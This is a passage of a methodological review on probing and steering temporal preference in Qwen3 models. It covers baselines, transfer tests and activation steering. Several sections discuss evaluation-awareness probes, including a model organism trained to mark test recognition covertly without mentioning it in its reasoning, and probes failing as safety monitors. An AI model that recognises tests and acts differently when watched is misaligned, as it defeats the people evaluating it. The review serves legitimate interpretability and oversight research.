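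*What is temporal awareness?* describes a code-writing test in which predictions from a function's name and inputs were as accurate as predictions from the model's internals. After that result, the project began running a "baseline staircase" on every probe.

For time horizon, a staircase could start with metadata, then move to a bag of words, averaged input embeddings and finally the layer of interest. Every step should use the same split, so that differences in accuracy come from the input. If the results were 54%, 82%, 90% and 99%, the probe would be 49 points above chance, but the model's layers would account for only the last 9. Reporting only the probe and a shuffled-label control would give the impression that the layers accounted for all 49.

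A small final step can still matter, because accuracy cannot rise much above 90%. It therefore helps to look separately at the examples that the word-based classifiers get wrong. If the probe gets nearly all of these right, it has access to information those classifiers lack. If there are only a few such examples, the dataset is too easy to show whether a probe detects meaning, and the researcher needs more options whose words point to the wrong label.

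### Whether words fade in deeper layers

People often trust a deep probe without these baselines because they believe that early layers deal with words and later ones with meaning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues say that the rise in accuracy from layer 0 to layer 26 is consistent with the model "progressively refining" its representation of time. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* tested how far wording continues to affect activations in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, and in two models trained to produce sentence embeddings.

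The main test used triplets consisting of a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the sentence but means something else. A triplet about time could be "Repair the dam this week", "Fix the barrier within seven days" and "Repair the dam this century". A layer passed on a triplet if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Failures became less common in the later layers but never disappeared.

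Instruction tuning helped mainly in the second half of the network. The embedding models, which are trained to judge similarity of meaning, almost always passed when the distractor changed a name in a factual statement, but struggled when it changed an attribute, such as a colour, or the relation between two things. A change from "this week" to "this century" is probably more like these harder cases.

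The paper's token-recovery probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network. They then improved somewhat before getting worse again near the end. The middle layers were also where shared words caused the most failures in the triplet test.

This is relevant to the choice of layer in Qwen3-32B. The best probes for explicit pairs were at layers 24 to 32 of 64, or 38–50% of the way through the network. That range mostly overlaps the weak region in the models the paper tested, which lay at about 40–60%, though Qwen3-32B may behave differently. Layer 26 of Qwen3-4B is deeper, at over 70%, where the models in the paper did better but still made errors.

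The triplet test measures the distance between whole activations, whereas a probe uses a single direction, which might not be affected by wording even at a layer where the overall distance is. The results therefore don't show that either Qwen3 probe is lexical, but they do mean that a probe on a deep layer still needs a baseline. Researchers could apply the triplet test to the probe's own score, which should be nearly the same for "this week" and "within seven days" and clearly higher for "this century".

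## Testing the probe on new wording, formats and tasks

Baselines can only reveal the shortcuts that a researcher thought to check. A probe that outperforms every baseline may still depend on some pattern in how its training prompts are written. The direct test is to run the probe, without retraining it, on prompts that don't follow that pattern.

### What a random split leaves untested

Researchers usually test a probe on a random fifth of their examples, which will have similar wording to the training examples. A word such as "build" will be about as common in the long-term options of both sets, so a probe that detects only this word will do about equally well on both. A good score on a random split therefore shows that the probe hasn't just memorised its training examples, but not whether it detects meaning or particular words.

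*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* describes a probe that classifies prompts as tests or ordinary requests. The probe was right about 99% of the time on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, but about 3% of the time when tests were formatted as ordinary requests and requests were formatted as tests.

A better method is to hold out a whole group of examples. With the implicit pairs for Qwen3-4B, a researcher could train on nine of the ten contrasts and test on the tenth, repeating this until each contrast has been held out once. A probe that relies on words peculiar to a few contrasts would do badly. One that relies on words common to all ten would still do well, so holding out whole templates, label styles or languages also helps.

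The researcher must not use the held-out group when choosing the layer or rescaling the activations. The researcher should also report accuracy for each group, because the probe can fail on one contrast even when its average accuracy is good. Ten contrasts give only ten tests of generality, no matter how many pairs each contains.

### The two temporal transfers

Both Qwen3 studies tested their probes on a kind of option that was absent from training. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained on pairs without time words (implicit pairs) and tested on pairs with them (explicit pairs). Mráz and Shenk did the reverse.

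| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | Implicit | Explicit |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind | 99.2% | 96.0–99.0% |
| Test pairs for the transfer | Explicit | Implicit |
| Accuracy after the transfer | Above 95% | 77.0–83.5% |

The Qwen3-4B probe's training options contained no words like "years", so its success on explicit pairs cannot come from having learned to associate such words with long-term options. Rios-Sialer and colleagues go further and conclude that the probe captures "a genuine temporal concept rather than vocabulary-specific features".

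That doesn't follow, because explicit options differ in more than their time words. Without the dates, "Technologies that matter" still sounds more visionary than "Products we can ship", so a probe for visionary language would classify both correctly. A simple check would be to delete the time phrases from the explicit options and run the probe again. If its accuracy stayed above 95%, the time phrases would have contributed almost nothing to the transfer.

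Another of their results suggests caution. At every layer, accuracy on the explicit pairs was close to accuracy on the implicit pairs, which was already about 80% at layer 0. The probe must therefore have transferred fairly well even at layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing. Related vocabulary in the two datasets is a more likely explanation than a concept of time.

Transfer from explicit to implicit pairs is harder because the probe can learn to use time words, which the implicit pairs lack. In Qwen3-32B, logistic regression fell from 99.0% to 83.5%, the two whitened probes from 99.0% to 80.3%, and the difference of means from 96.0% to 77.0%. Logistic regression kept about two-thirds of its advantage over chance (33.5 of 49 points), and the difference of means kept somewhat less (27 of 46). These probes probably relied partly on time words, but they had also learned something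 the implicit options share.

The figures for implicit pairs are slightly inflated because Mráz and Shenk report results from the best layer for each test. For logistic regression, the best layer was 28 on explicit pairs and 24 on implicit ones.

A fall in accuracy may exaggerate how badly a direction transfers. Suppose long-term options score +2 and short-term options −2 in the training format, and a new format adds 3 to every score. The scores become +5 and +1, so a probe with its threshold at 0 classifies every option as long-term, and its accuracy is 50%. Yet every long-term option still scores higher than every short-term one. Researchers should also report how often the long-term option in each pair scores higher, to distinguish a misplaced threshold from a direction that no longer works.

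The table does not establish that the smaller model has the more general representation of time, because the studies also differ in the direction of transfer and in the activations they use (the last token of the option in one, an average over the answer in the other). Running both transfers in both models would separate these factors. If the probe trained on explicit examples lost more in transfer in each model, the time words in its training data would be the likely cause.

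Even perfect transfer in both directions would not rule out that the probe detects a correlated concept. The long-term options in both studies tend to be more abstract, so a probe that detected only abstraction would pass the test. The test set has to include options that reverse this correlation, such as replacing roof tiles in 2050, which is long-term but concrete.

### Changing the format

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has produced stricter tests of this kind. Researchers usually train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. The benchmark questions have a rigid layout, often with lettered answers, so the probe may learn the layout.

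*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* crosses context with format, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It takes test questions from three benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics, and ordinary requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. For tests in a casual format, it uses the first turn of each dialogue in MuTual, a dialogue comprehension test.

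For ordinary requests in a benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3 sorted the ShareGPT requests by the benchmark they would suit and rewrote the suitable ones. The instructions for multiple-choice rewrites required four options and forbade any mention of an evaluation. These are the shares of prompts that two probes classified as evaluations at layer 24:

| Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
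|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was trained only on the combinations in the top two rows, and its predictions follow the format almost perfectly. Results were similar at other layers from 8 to 31. The paired probe was trained on all four combinations.

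Length probably doesn't explain the standard probe's errors, because the study sampled ShareGPT requests to match the length distribution of the benchmark questions, leaving 1,076 prompts of each kind. Before matching, the median length was 113 characters for the requests and 248 for the benchmark questions. Formal language doesn't explain the errors either. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the requests in an academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none as evaluations.

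Some early rewrites accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe classified as evaluations from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the leaked answers had made the format effect look smaller than it was.

These results show that the standard probe tracks a prompt's format rather than its source. It is less clear whether the probe fails to track evaluation awareness, because the labels are based on the prompt's source. A user's request rewritten with four lettered answers looks like a test question, and a model might well identify it as one. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue may contain no sign that it comes from a test. In both cases, the probe could disagree with the label and still correctly indicate whether the model identifies the prompt as a test.

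The paper says that the paired probe "successfully learns the underlying concept". The test gives only limited support for this claim, because the test prompts were a random 20% of the same four collections used for training. The probe could instead have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues and DeepSeek's rewrites. It could also have used length as a cue, since MuTual turns are shorter than the other prompts.

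The only prompts from new sources were 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks for testing model safety. Both probes classified all of them as ordinary use. The paper concludes that such probes are not general-purpose safety monitors. But the rest of the study labels a prompt's context by its source. By that standard, all 920 were evaluation prompts and the paired probe misclassified every one, which is a good reason to doubt that it learned a general concept of evaluation.

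### Changing the prompts that define the direction

A researcher can also keep the test prompts fixed and change the prompts used to find the direction. As described earlier, Noël built 36 directions by wrapping the same tasks in different announcements of an evaluation or of ordinary use, and found that they differed quite a lot. This variation matters most when someone uses the scores to compare models.

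Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that larger models separate tests from ordinary use more strongly, while Manek (2026) found that they do so less strongly. Noël tried to reproduce both results with four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and scored each model by how far its AUROC was from 0.5 at the layer where that distance was greatest.

In one comparison, every direction used the same announcement of an evaluation. The score's correlation with the logarithm of model size was +0.94 when the contrasting prompt described an agent partway through a job, and −0.82 when it described a private everyday chat. Across all 36 directions, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative.

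Four models are very few for a correlation, so the trends could be noise. To check, Noël split the test items in half and recalculated the trends for each half. The two sets of trends agreed well (a correlation of 0.87 after correcting for the smaller samples). Positive and negative trends also both appeared in the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families. The trend with model size therefore depends largely on the wording of the announcement.

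Noël uses a formula from the theory of psychological measurement to show why more test items do not help:

reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance due to real differences between models, F is how much those differences change with the framing, I is how much they change with the test items, and R is the remaining variance. The researcher uses k framings and n sets of items. Adding items shrinks only I/n and R/(kn), and F was about 13 times as large as I. With one framing, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

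By convention, 0.80 is good enough, and Noël estimates that reaching it would take about nine framings if models differ as much as published scores suggest. The exact figures may not apply to other models or to time, but researchers could do the same calculation for temporal probes. They could build a direction from each of several layouts and check whether the differences between Qwen3 models persist when the layout changes.

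Noël also shows that 50% can be the wrong benchmark for a transferred direction. Using Manek's prompts, Noël flipped the labels of randomly chosen pairs, so the resulting directions carried no information about evaluation. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, depending on the model and prompt layout.

The score comes from the best layer and doesn't depend on which class falls on which side of the direction. The test prompts also differ so much from user requests in surface form that many arbitrary directions separate the two. Anyone reporting that a temporal probe transfers should run the same check on the temporal pairs by flipping labels at random, rebuilding the direction, and applying it to the other dataset with the same rule for choosing a layer.

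### Testing probes against a known answer

Another problem with evaluation-awareness probes is that nobody knows whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. To get around this, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known property so that researchers can study it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, they trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning.

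They first trained the model on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models, called X100, that behave this way, and then on reasoning from which another model had removed any discussion of evaluations or the sign. When the system prompt identified it as an X100 model, it wrote the sign for 99.7% of MMLU questions, 14.8% of real user conversations in WildChat and 5.0% of harmful requests in HarmBench. Adding a statement that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. Adding a statement that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate to below 1% on all 14 datasets reported for this condition.

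Donnelly and colleagues then built ten probes from the original model's activations and applied them to the organism's. For each of four datasets, they measured how well a probe separated prompts that would lead to the sign from those that would not. Comparing prompts within a dataset removes most of the format differences that helped the standard Llama probe.

The best probe was built from examples in which the original model had written in its reasoning that it might be taking a test. It used the activation just before the model began to reason and had a median AUC of 0.661. It scored 0.794 on WildChat but was close to chance on the two datasets made for studying evaluation awareness. Four probes built from contrasting prompts, the kind that Noël studied, had median AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

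One of those four scored 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, which would look like a success if BBH were the only test. But every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a high score on BBH could reflect nothing more than that word.

Two other ways of interpreting activations had medians of 0.717 and 0.632. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The organism is not a conclusive test, though, because its sign reflects a particular kind of recognition. The sign tended to appear on prompts that the original model had labelled as test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not on prompts that had elicited suspicion of an evaluator's intent from that model (−0.09). A probe for such suspicion could therefore work as intended and still score badly on this organism.

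Training may also have changed how the organism represents evaluations, so probes trained on the original model would miss the new representation. Training a probe on the organism's own signs would help test this. If that probe did well on held-out datasets, the information would be readable and the existing probes would be using the wrong directions.

### Same words, different meaning

The reverse test keeps the words and changes the meaning. "Hire 2 people for 40 years" and "Hire 40 people for 2 years" contain the same words, so a bag-of-words classifier has to give them the same score. A probe for time horizon should score the first much higher. It could still do this by detecting the phrase "40 years", so a stronger test keeps the whole option fixed and changes only its context.

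In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test whether a probe detects how much a model favours a task or just what the task is about. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and fitted a utility to each task from the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of each task prompt.

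| Model | Correlation on new tasks | Correlation on topics left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

A probe might predict utilities by detecting a task's topic, such as maths, if tasks on that topic usually have high utility for the model. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the probe performed only slightly worse on new topics. Probes trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model did worse, and the gap was larger on new topics.

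Gilg and colleagues then put instructions such as "you adore cheese" before the tasks. This changed both the model's choices and the probe's scores. For tasks about the subject of the instruction, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

In this simple version, the probe might respond only to a match between "cheese" in the instruction and "cheese" in the task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, describes a better control. One instruction said that the model was passionate about cheese and found maths tedious, and another said that it loved maths and found cheese boring. Both instructions mention cheese and maths, so the match is present either way. Across many such pairs, changes in the probe's score still correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

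The report also used ten-sentence biographies that were identical except for one sentence, which expressed either an interest in a subject or a dislike of it. The experimenters ranked 50 tasks by how much the probe's score rose when the biography expressed the interest. The task on the relevant subject came first in 36 of 40 comparisons and second in the other four.

Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and gave Gemma a response that complied with each. In Gemma's normal role, the harmful versions scored an average of 4.52 lower on the probe than the harmless ones. When a prompt told Gemma to be evil, they scored 1.15 higher. With the text-embedding probe, the harmful versions scored lower both times, by 3.23 in the normal role and 1.01 under the evil persona.

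The task text was the same in both roles, so a probe that responded to it alone could not have reversed its ranking. The words of the persona prompt did change, and attention can carry information about them to the position that the probe reads. The text-embedding probe provides a useful check because its input included the same words. It reversed its ranking of true and false statements when the prompt included an instruction to lie, so it could respond to instructions.

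The probe's success with other personas was uneven. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the normal assistant's, while the probe's predictions for the evil persona correlated at +0.24 with its utilities. The predictions were poor, but this difference shows that the probe was not just predicting what the normal assistant would like. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe trained on the normal assistant did not transfer at all to a version of the model fine-tuned to be sadistic.

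Gilg and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the tokens of the first task and subtracted it from the tokens of the second. Increasing the strength from −6% to +6% of the typical length of an activation raised Gemma's probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction had no effect. The probe's direction did not produce a comparable change in Qwen-3.5-122B.

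A temporal version could use the idea behind the cheese and maths instructions. One context would be "The bridge opens tonight and the tunnel opens in 2080", and the other would swap "bridge" and "tunnel". Both would be paired with the option "Attend the opening of the tunnel". The two prompts would contain the same words, but a temporal probe that reads the last word of the option should score the option as long-term after the first context and short-term after the second.

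### Reading the four cells

Suppose that every long-term option in the training data is in a formal memo and every short-term option is in a chat message. A crossed test set adds long-term chat messages and short-term memos. To see what different probes would do, let the score be

s = a·T + f·F + c + noise

T is +1 for long-term options and −1 for short-term ones. F is +1 for memos and −1 for chat messages. The weights a and f are the probe's sensitivity to time and to format, c is any error in the threshold, and the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often four such probes would be right:

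| Probe | Long-term memo | Short-term chat | Long-term chat | Short-term memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format reader (a = 0, f = 2) | 98% | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Concept reader (a = 2, f = 0) | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Mixture (a = 1.2, f = 0.8) | 98% | 98% | 66% | 66% |
| Concept reader with a misplaced threshold (a = 2, f = 0, c = 1.5) | Nearly 100% | 69% | Nearly 100% | 69% |

A random split of the training data would contain only the first two kinds of option, and the format reader, the concept reader and the mixture are equally accurate on those.

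When c is zero, a researcher can calculate the weights from the accuracies. In a normal distribution, 98% corresponds to about 2.0 standard deviations and 66% to about 0.4. These values are a + f and a − f, so half their sum gives a = 1.2 and half their difference gives f = 0.8. The same calculation separates preference from order bias.

A probe can produce the concept reader's pattern without reading the intended concept. If the short-term options are also the urgent ones in all four cells, a probe for urgency will produce the same row.

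In the same order of cells, the standard evaluation probe in Llama was right 98.8%, 100%, 0% and 5.5% of the time, almost exactly the format reader's pattern. The paired probe was right 98.5%, 100%, 100% and 92.8% of the time, much like a concept reader. But it had trained on all four collections, so it would get the same figures if it had only learned to tell the collections apart. The pattern is evidence of a concept only if at least the last two cells come from sources the probe has never seen.

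## Steering the choice and checking what the vector changes

A probe can pass every test on new prompts even if the model makes no use of the information that the probe reads. Steering changes the activations themselves by adding a vector that researchers built, so it can put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. If the model then chooses later outcomes more often, the vector has affected its choices. The vector may have changed how much weight the model gives to distant outcomes, or it may only have made certain words, letters or positions more likely.

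### Contrastive activation addition

Both Qwen3 studies use a method called contrastive activation addition, or CAA. An earlier version, described in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), subtracts the activation for one prompt from the activation for another, such as a prompt about hate from a prompt about love. With only two prompts, every difference between them ends up in the vector. CAA, the method of *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), averages over many pairs:

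d = average of (h_long − h_short) over all pairs, rescaled to length one

h ← h + αd

The average keeps whatever consistently differs within the pairs, and most of the rest cancels out.

Answer letters can survive this averaging. In the original format, both texts in a pair contain the same question and the same two lettered options, and differ only in the answer letter at the end. The researcher reads the activation at that letter, so each difference combines the meaning of the choice with the letter itself. If the long-term option is B in a share q of the pairs, the average (before rescaling) contains

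(2q − 1) · (activation for "B" − activation for "A")

This term is zero when q is exactly 0.5. If the long-term option is B in 60% of pairs, a fifth of the letter difference remains. Assigning letters at random to 100 pairs typically leaves about a tenth, so exact balancing is better. A vector can also encode position. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) describes steering vectors built only from the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions.

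The vectors for temporal preference avoid this problem because each training text contains a single answer and no option letters. But these vectors can encode words from the answers instead. The Qwen3-32B vector, derived from explicit pairs, could encode "years", and the Qwen3-4B vector, derived from implicit pairs, could encode "build" and "fix".

### Raising the score in Qwen3-4B

Rios-Sialer and colleagues computed their vector at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate, and added it at every token position in one layer at a time. They tested it on 20 held-out explicit questions, scoring the gap in average log-probability per token between the texts of the long-term and short-term options. The gap was 0.17 without steering, and steering at layer 22 with a strength of 50 raised it to 1.39. They converted this rise of 1.22 into an odds ratio, e^1.22 ≈ 3.39.

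This ratio is per token because the score is an average over tokens. For two options of six tokens each, the odds between the whole texts would change by a factor of 3.39^6, or about 1,500. Neither figure measures how often the model would choose the long-term option, because the score only compares the probabilities of two texts. A vector that made phrases like "10 years" more probable in any context would also raise the score.

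They also steered the model's answers to 13 open-ended questions, such as what a team should focus on during a major organisational challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At layer 22, a strength of +50 raised the average rating by 2.2 points, and −50 lowered it by 4.0. The model wrote about resilience under positive steering and about deadlines under negative steering. But the rating criteria included how often time-related keywords appeared, so a change in vocabulary could have moved the ratings without any change in priorities.

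The tabulated scores for the 20 questions cover only positive strengths, so the evidence that the vector works in both directions comes from these ratings. Rios-Sialer and colleagues do not report a random-vector control for either test. This omission matters because a strength of 50 is close to 60, the strength at which the model's output became incoherent in pilot runs.

### Changing the choices of Qwen3-32B

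Mráz and Shenk had the model choose between two options and added their vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token it generated. They tested seven layers from 24 to 48, with strengths up to 128 in each direction. Layer 44 had the largest effect on the 100 held-out explicit questions. These are the shares of long-term choices among the answers that their parser could classify:

| Steering at layer 44 | Most probable answer | Sampled answers |
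|---|---|---|
| −128 | 33.7% | 40.6% |
| None | 76.8% | 74.3% |
| +128 | 93.1% | 91.4% |

The effect looks lopsided because the model already chose the long-term option in most cases. Negative steering divided the odds of a long-term choice by about 6.5, and positive steering multiplied them by about 4.

Unclassified answers do not explain the increase in long-term choices. The parser failed to classify 12% of sampled answers at +128 and 7% without steering. Even if every unclassified answer at +128 were a short-term choice, the long-term share would be 80%. That is still higher than the share without steering, which would be at most 76% if every unclassified answer were long-term.

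The vector is also unlikely to work by making the model favour an option's position. The options appeared in random order, so the long-term option came first in about half of the questions. If the vector only made the model favour the first option, the share of long-term choices would move towards 50%. Steering in one direction moved the share well past 50%, and steering in the other moved it away from 50%.

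As a control, Mráz and Shenk added a random vector of the same length, perpendicular to d. On the explicit questions, the random vector changed the share of long-term choices by at most 5.6 percentage points, while the shares under the two directions of CAA steering at layer 44 differed by 59.4 points. On the implicit questions, the random vector changed the share by at most 5.5 points, and the CAA gap at layer 44 was 36.5 points.

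At the other six layers, the gap on the implicit questions ranged from 4.6 to 14.6 points. A random vector that moved choices 5.5 points up with one sign and 5.5 points down with the other would produce an 11-point gap. The paper's claim that steering works across middle and late layers is therefore well supported for explicit questions but much less so for implicit ones.

### From long-term answers to money

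Mráz and Shenk then used the same vector, without further training, on questions in which a user asks whether to take one sum of money now or another after a delay. To summarise the 768 answers, they defined an area-equivalent indifference multiplier, which estimates how many times larger the later sum must be before the model chooses it.

For each delay, they took the ratios of the later sum to the immediate one, from 1 to 100, and placed them on a logarithmic scale. They then computed A, the average share of answers that chose the immediate sum, weighting each ratio by the length of the scale around it. The scale starts at 1 and ends at 100, so the multiplier works out as

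m* = 100^A

Suppose the model takes the immediate sum when the later sum is up to twice as large, and waits when it is at least five times as large. The formula puts the multiplier m* halfway between 2 and 5 on the logarithmic scale, at 3.16. If the model also took the immediate sum at a ratio of 5, m* would rise to 7.1, and if it did so at 10 as well, to 31.6, so a few answers at high ratios can change m* a lot.

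These were the results at layer 40, with the multiplier averaged (geometrically) over the 12 delays:

| Steering at layer 40 | Indifference multiplier | Choices of the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| +128 | 1.12 | 80.4% |

A model that answered at random would have A = 0.5 and a multiplier of 10, so the rise from 2.67 to 8.34 could partly reflect noisier answers. Noise can't fully explain the rise, because a model answering at random would choose the later sum half the time, not 36.3%. Noise also can't explain the fall to 1.12, which is further from 10 than 2.67 is.

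The gap was widest at the longest delay, ten years, where the multiplier under negative steering was more than 56 times the one under positive steering. Under negative steering, every classifiable answer was for the immediate sum, even when the later one was 100 times as large, so the true indifference point, if there is one, is above 100. Mráz and Shenk entered it as 100, which makes 56 a lower bound on the gap.

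Over a ten-year delay, the negatively steered model turned down a return of 58% a year, while the positively steered model would wait for about 6% a year. The median gap across the 12 delays was much smaller, at 4.9-fold.

Random vectors had inconsistent effects on this task. With the CAA vector, the multiplier under negative steering was 4.55 to 14.46 times the one under positive steering, depending on the layer. With random vectors, the ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69. A ratio of 0.39 is a 2.6-fold difference in the opposite direction, so large random disturbances also change the answers.

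### What the transfer to money adds

Success on held-out explicit questions is fairly weak evidence of a temporal feature, because their long-term options, like those in the training data, mention years and tend to sound strategic. A vector that made such language more probable could increase long-term choices without affecting how the model weighs time.

The money questions remove most of these cues. Both options are plain sums of money, neither more visionary or abstract than the other, and the wording stays the same as the amounts and delays change. A general preference for strategic language would not obviously lead the model to choose $200 in a year over $100 now. The transfer is therefore better evidence than any number of new questions written like the old ones.

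The pattern across delays also fits a change in discounting. Under the hyperbolic formula, an agent is indifferent when the later sum is 1 + kD times the immediate one. Raising k from 0.001 to 0.01 increases this multiplier from 1.007 to 1.07 at seven days, but from 4.65 to 37.5 at ten years. Mráz and Shenk likewise found most of the movement at long delays. A constant push towards waiting should instead shift the logarithm of the multiplier about equally at every delay, if the model responds equally strongly to the ratio of the two sums at each delay. This condition may well not hold, and the multiplier cannot fall below 1, which limits the effect of positive steering at short delays.

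The vector could still affect the choice partly by pushing the model towards words about waiting. The immediate option always contains "now", the later option always names a delay, and the model has to answer in a few words. A vector built partly from words like "days" and "years" might therefore make "now" a less probable answer. The immediate sum also always comes first in these questions, so a push towards the second option would look like patience, which it would not on the explicit questions.

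Researchers could test these explanations with three changes to the task:

- **Reverse the order.** If the effect shrinks when the later sum comes first, part of it was a position effect.
- **Look at equal sums.** In 96 of the 768 questions, the later sum is the same as the immediate one. A patient agent gains nothing by waiting, but a push towards waiting would make the model wait anyway. The indifference multiplier gives these questions only about 0.1% of the weight, so the researcher has to look at the choices themselves.
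- **Ask about costs.** Suppose the user must pay $100 now or $150 in a year. An agent that discounts heavily postpones the payment, and a patient agent pays now. Positive steering should therefore produce more "now" answers if it makes the model patient, but fewer if it only favours waiting.

The question about costs is probably the most informative, because patience and words of waiting predict opposite changes.

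### Reading layers and steering layers

In Qwen3-4B, the vector worked best several layers before the layer where the probe was most accurate. These are the scores that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report for the 20 questions, which started from 0.17:

| Layer | Score at strength 20 | Score at strength 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| 21 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 22 | 0.68 | 1.39 |
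| 23 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| 24 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 25 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 26 | 0.40 | – |
| 27 | 0.35 | – |

Their explanation is that an intervention can redirect the computation in the middle layers, while later layers gather the result into a form that is easy to read. Researchers should therefore not choose a steering layer by probe accuracy.

In Qwen3-32B, the difference-of-means probe read explicit answers best at layer 24, but the vector changed choices most at layer 44. The best steering layer therefore came well after the best reading layer, whereas in the small model it came before.

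The best layer also depended on the task. In the sampled money answers, the multiplier under negative steering was about 14 times the one under positive steering at layer 32, but only about 4 times at layer 44, the smallest ratio of the seven layers. Layer 44 had the largest effect on long-term answers, so "the layer that controls temporal preference" is not well defined for this model. One possible reason for the difference is that steering at layer 44 acts partly on the wording of the options, which matters more in the explicit questions.

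The gap in Qwen3-4B also has simpler possible explanations. A vector added at layer 19 passes through more layers that can act on it than one added at layer 26.

The same strength can also be a weaker intervention at a later layer. In Qwen3-32B, the average activation length grew from 202 at layer 24 to 355 at layer 48, so a strength of 128 fell from 63% of that length to 36%. If activations in Qwen3-4B also grow with depth, the fixed strength may explain part of the decline after layer 22. A fairer comparison would compute a vector at each layer and scale it to the same percentage of that layer's activation length.

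### When the answer labels change

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) developed a direct test for answer labels. They used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected, for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then kept each vector fixed and changed which letter stood for which answer.

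Suppose a vector pushes from "taboo" towards "expected", and the letter for "expected" changes from C to A. The vector should now favour A if it encodes the meaning, but still favour C if it encodes the letter. With the original letters, the vectors changed the log-probability margin by 4.63. Under the five other assignments of letters to meanings, they moved it by 3.00 to 4.13 towards the old letters, but by only −0.97 to 2.18 towards the intended meaning.

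The effect persisted, though more weakly, when the labels were X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, so it did not depend only on the letters A, B and C. A vector that had steered the choice towards C tended to steer it towards Z or 3. Reordering the rows showed that this was mostly due to the label, not its position on the page.

Gao and colleagues also found that a small part of a vector can produce nearly all of its effect. They identified the directions to which the answer letters' scores were most sensitive, then split each vector into a part along those directions and a remainder. The first part made up 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder kept 1.0%. Similarly, a temporal vector could mostly represent time but change choices through a small component that affects particular words.

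The result varied by dataset and model. On a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the vectors followed the meaning under all five new assignments. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the vectors followed the letters in three models and the meaning in Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers therefore have to run the test on the dataset they are studying.

The option letters are probably a minor source of error in the two Qwen3 studies. The letter effect fell by 98% when Gao and colleagues read the activations before the answer options appeared in the prompt, and the temporal vectors come from texts with no list of options. The words in the answers remain a much more likely source of error.

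A steering vector can also affect multiple-choice answers differently from free-form ones. Gao and colleagues tested published CAA vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly raised the score for the refusing option in A/B questions but did not clearly increase refusals in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the A/B score but made open-ended answers more sycophantic.

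### What the other controls exclude

Each control excludes a different explanation of a steering effect, and the two studies ran few of them:

| Control | Explanation it can exclude | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched random vectors | Any disturbance of that size | Not reported | One vector per layer, for choices and money |
| Swapped labels and order | A push towards a letter or position | Not reported for steering | Random order for choices, fixed order for money |
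| Removing the direct effect on output words | The vector only makes certain words more probable | Not reported | Not reported |
| A vector from time vocabulary alone | Associations with words like "years" | Not reported, but the training pairs omit time words | Not reported |
| Unrelated tasks | Damage or a general change in style | Not reported, apart from a note on incoherence | TravelPlanner only |
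| Prompting | An effect no different from that of an instruction | Not reported | Not reported, and listed as a limitation |

A random vector is a fairly weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. It mainly tests whether noise changes the choices. A stronger control, which Noël used for probes, is to flip the labels of randomly chosen pairs and recompute the vector. Steering with vectors for other real contrasts, such as formal against informal answers, would show whether any meaningful vector has the same effect.

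#### Direct effects on words

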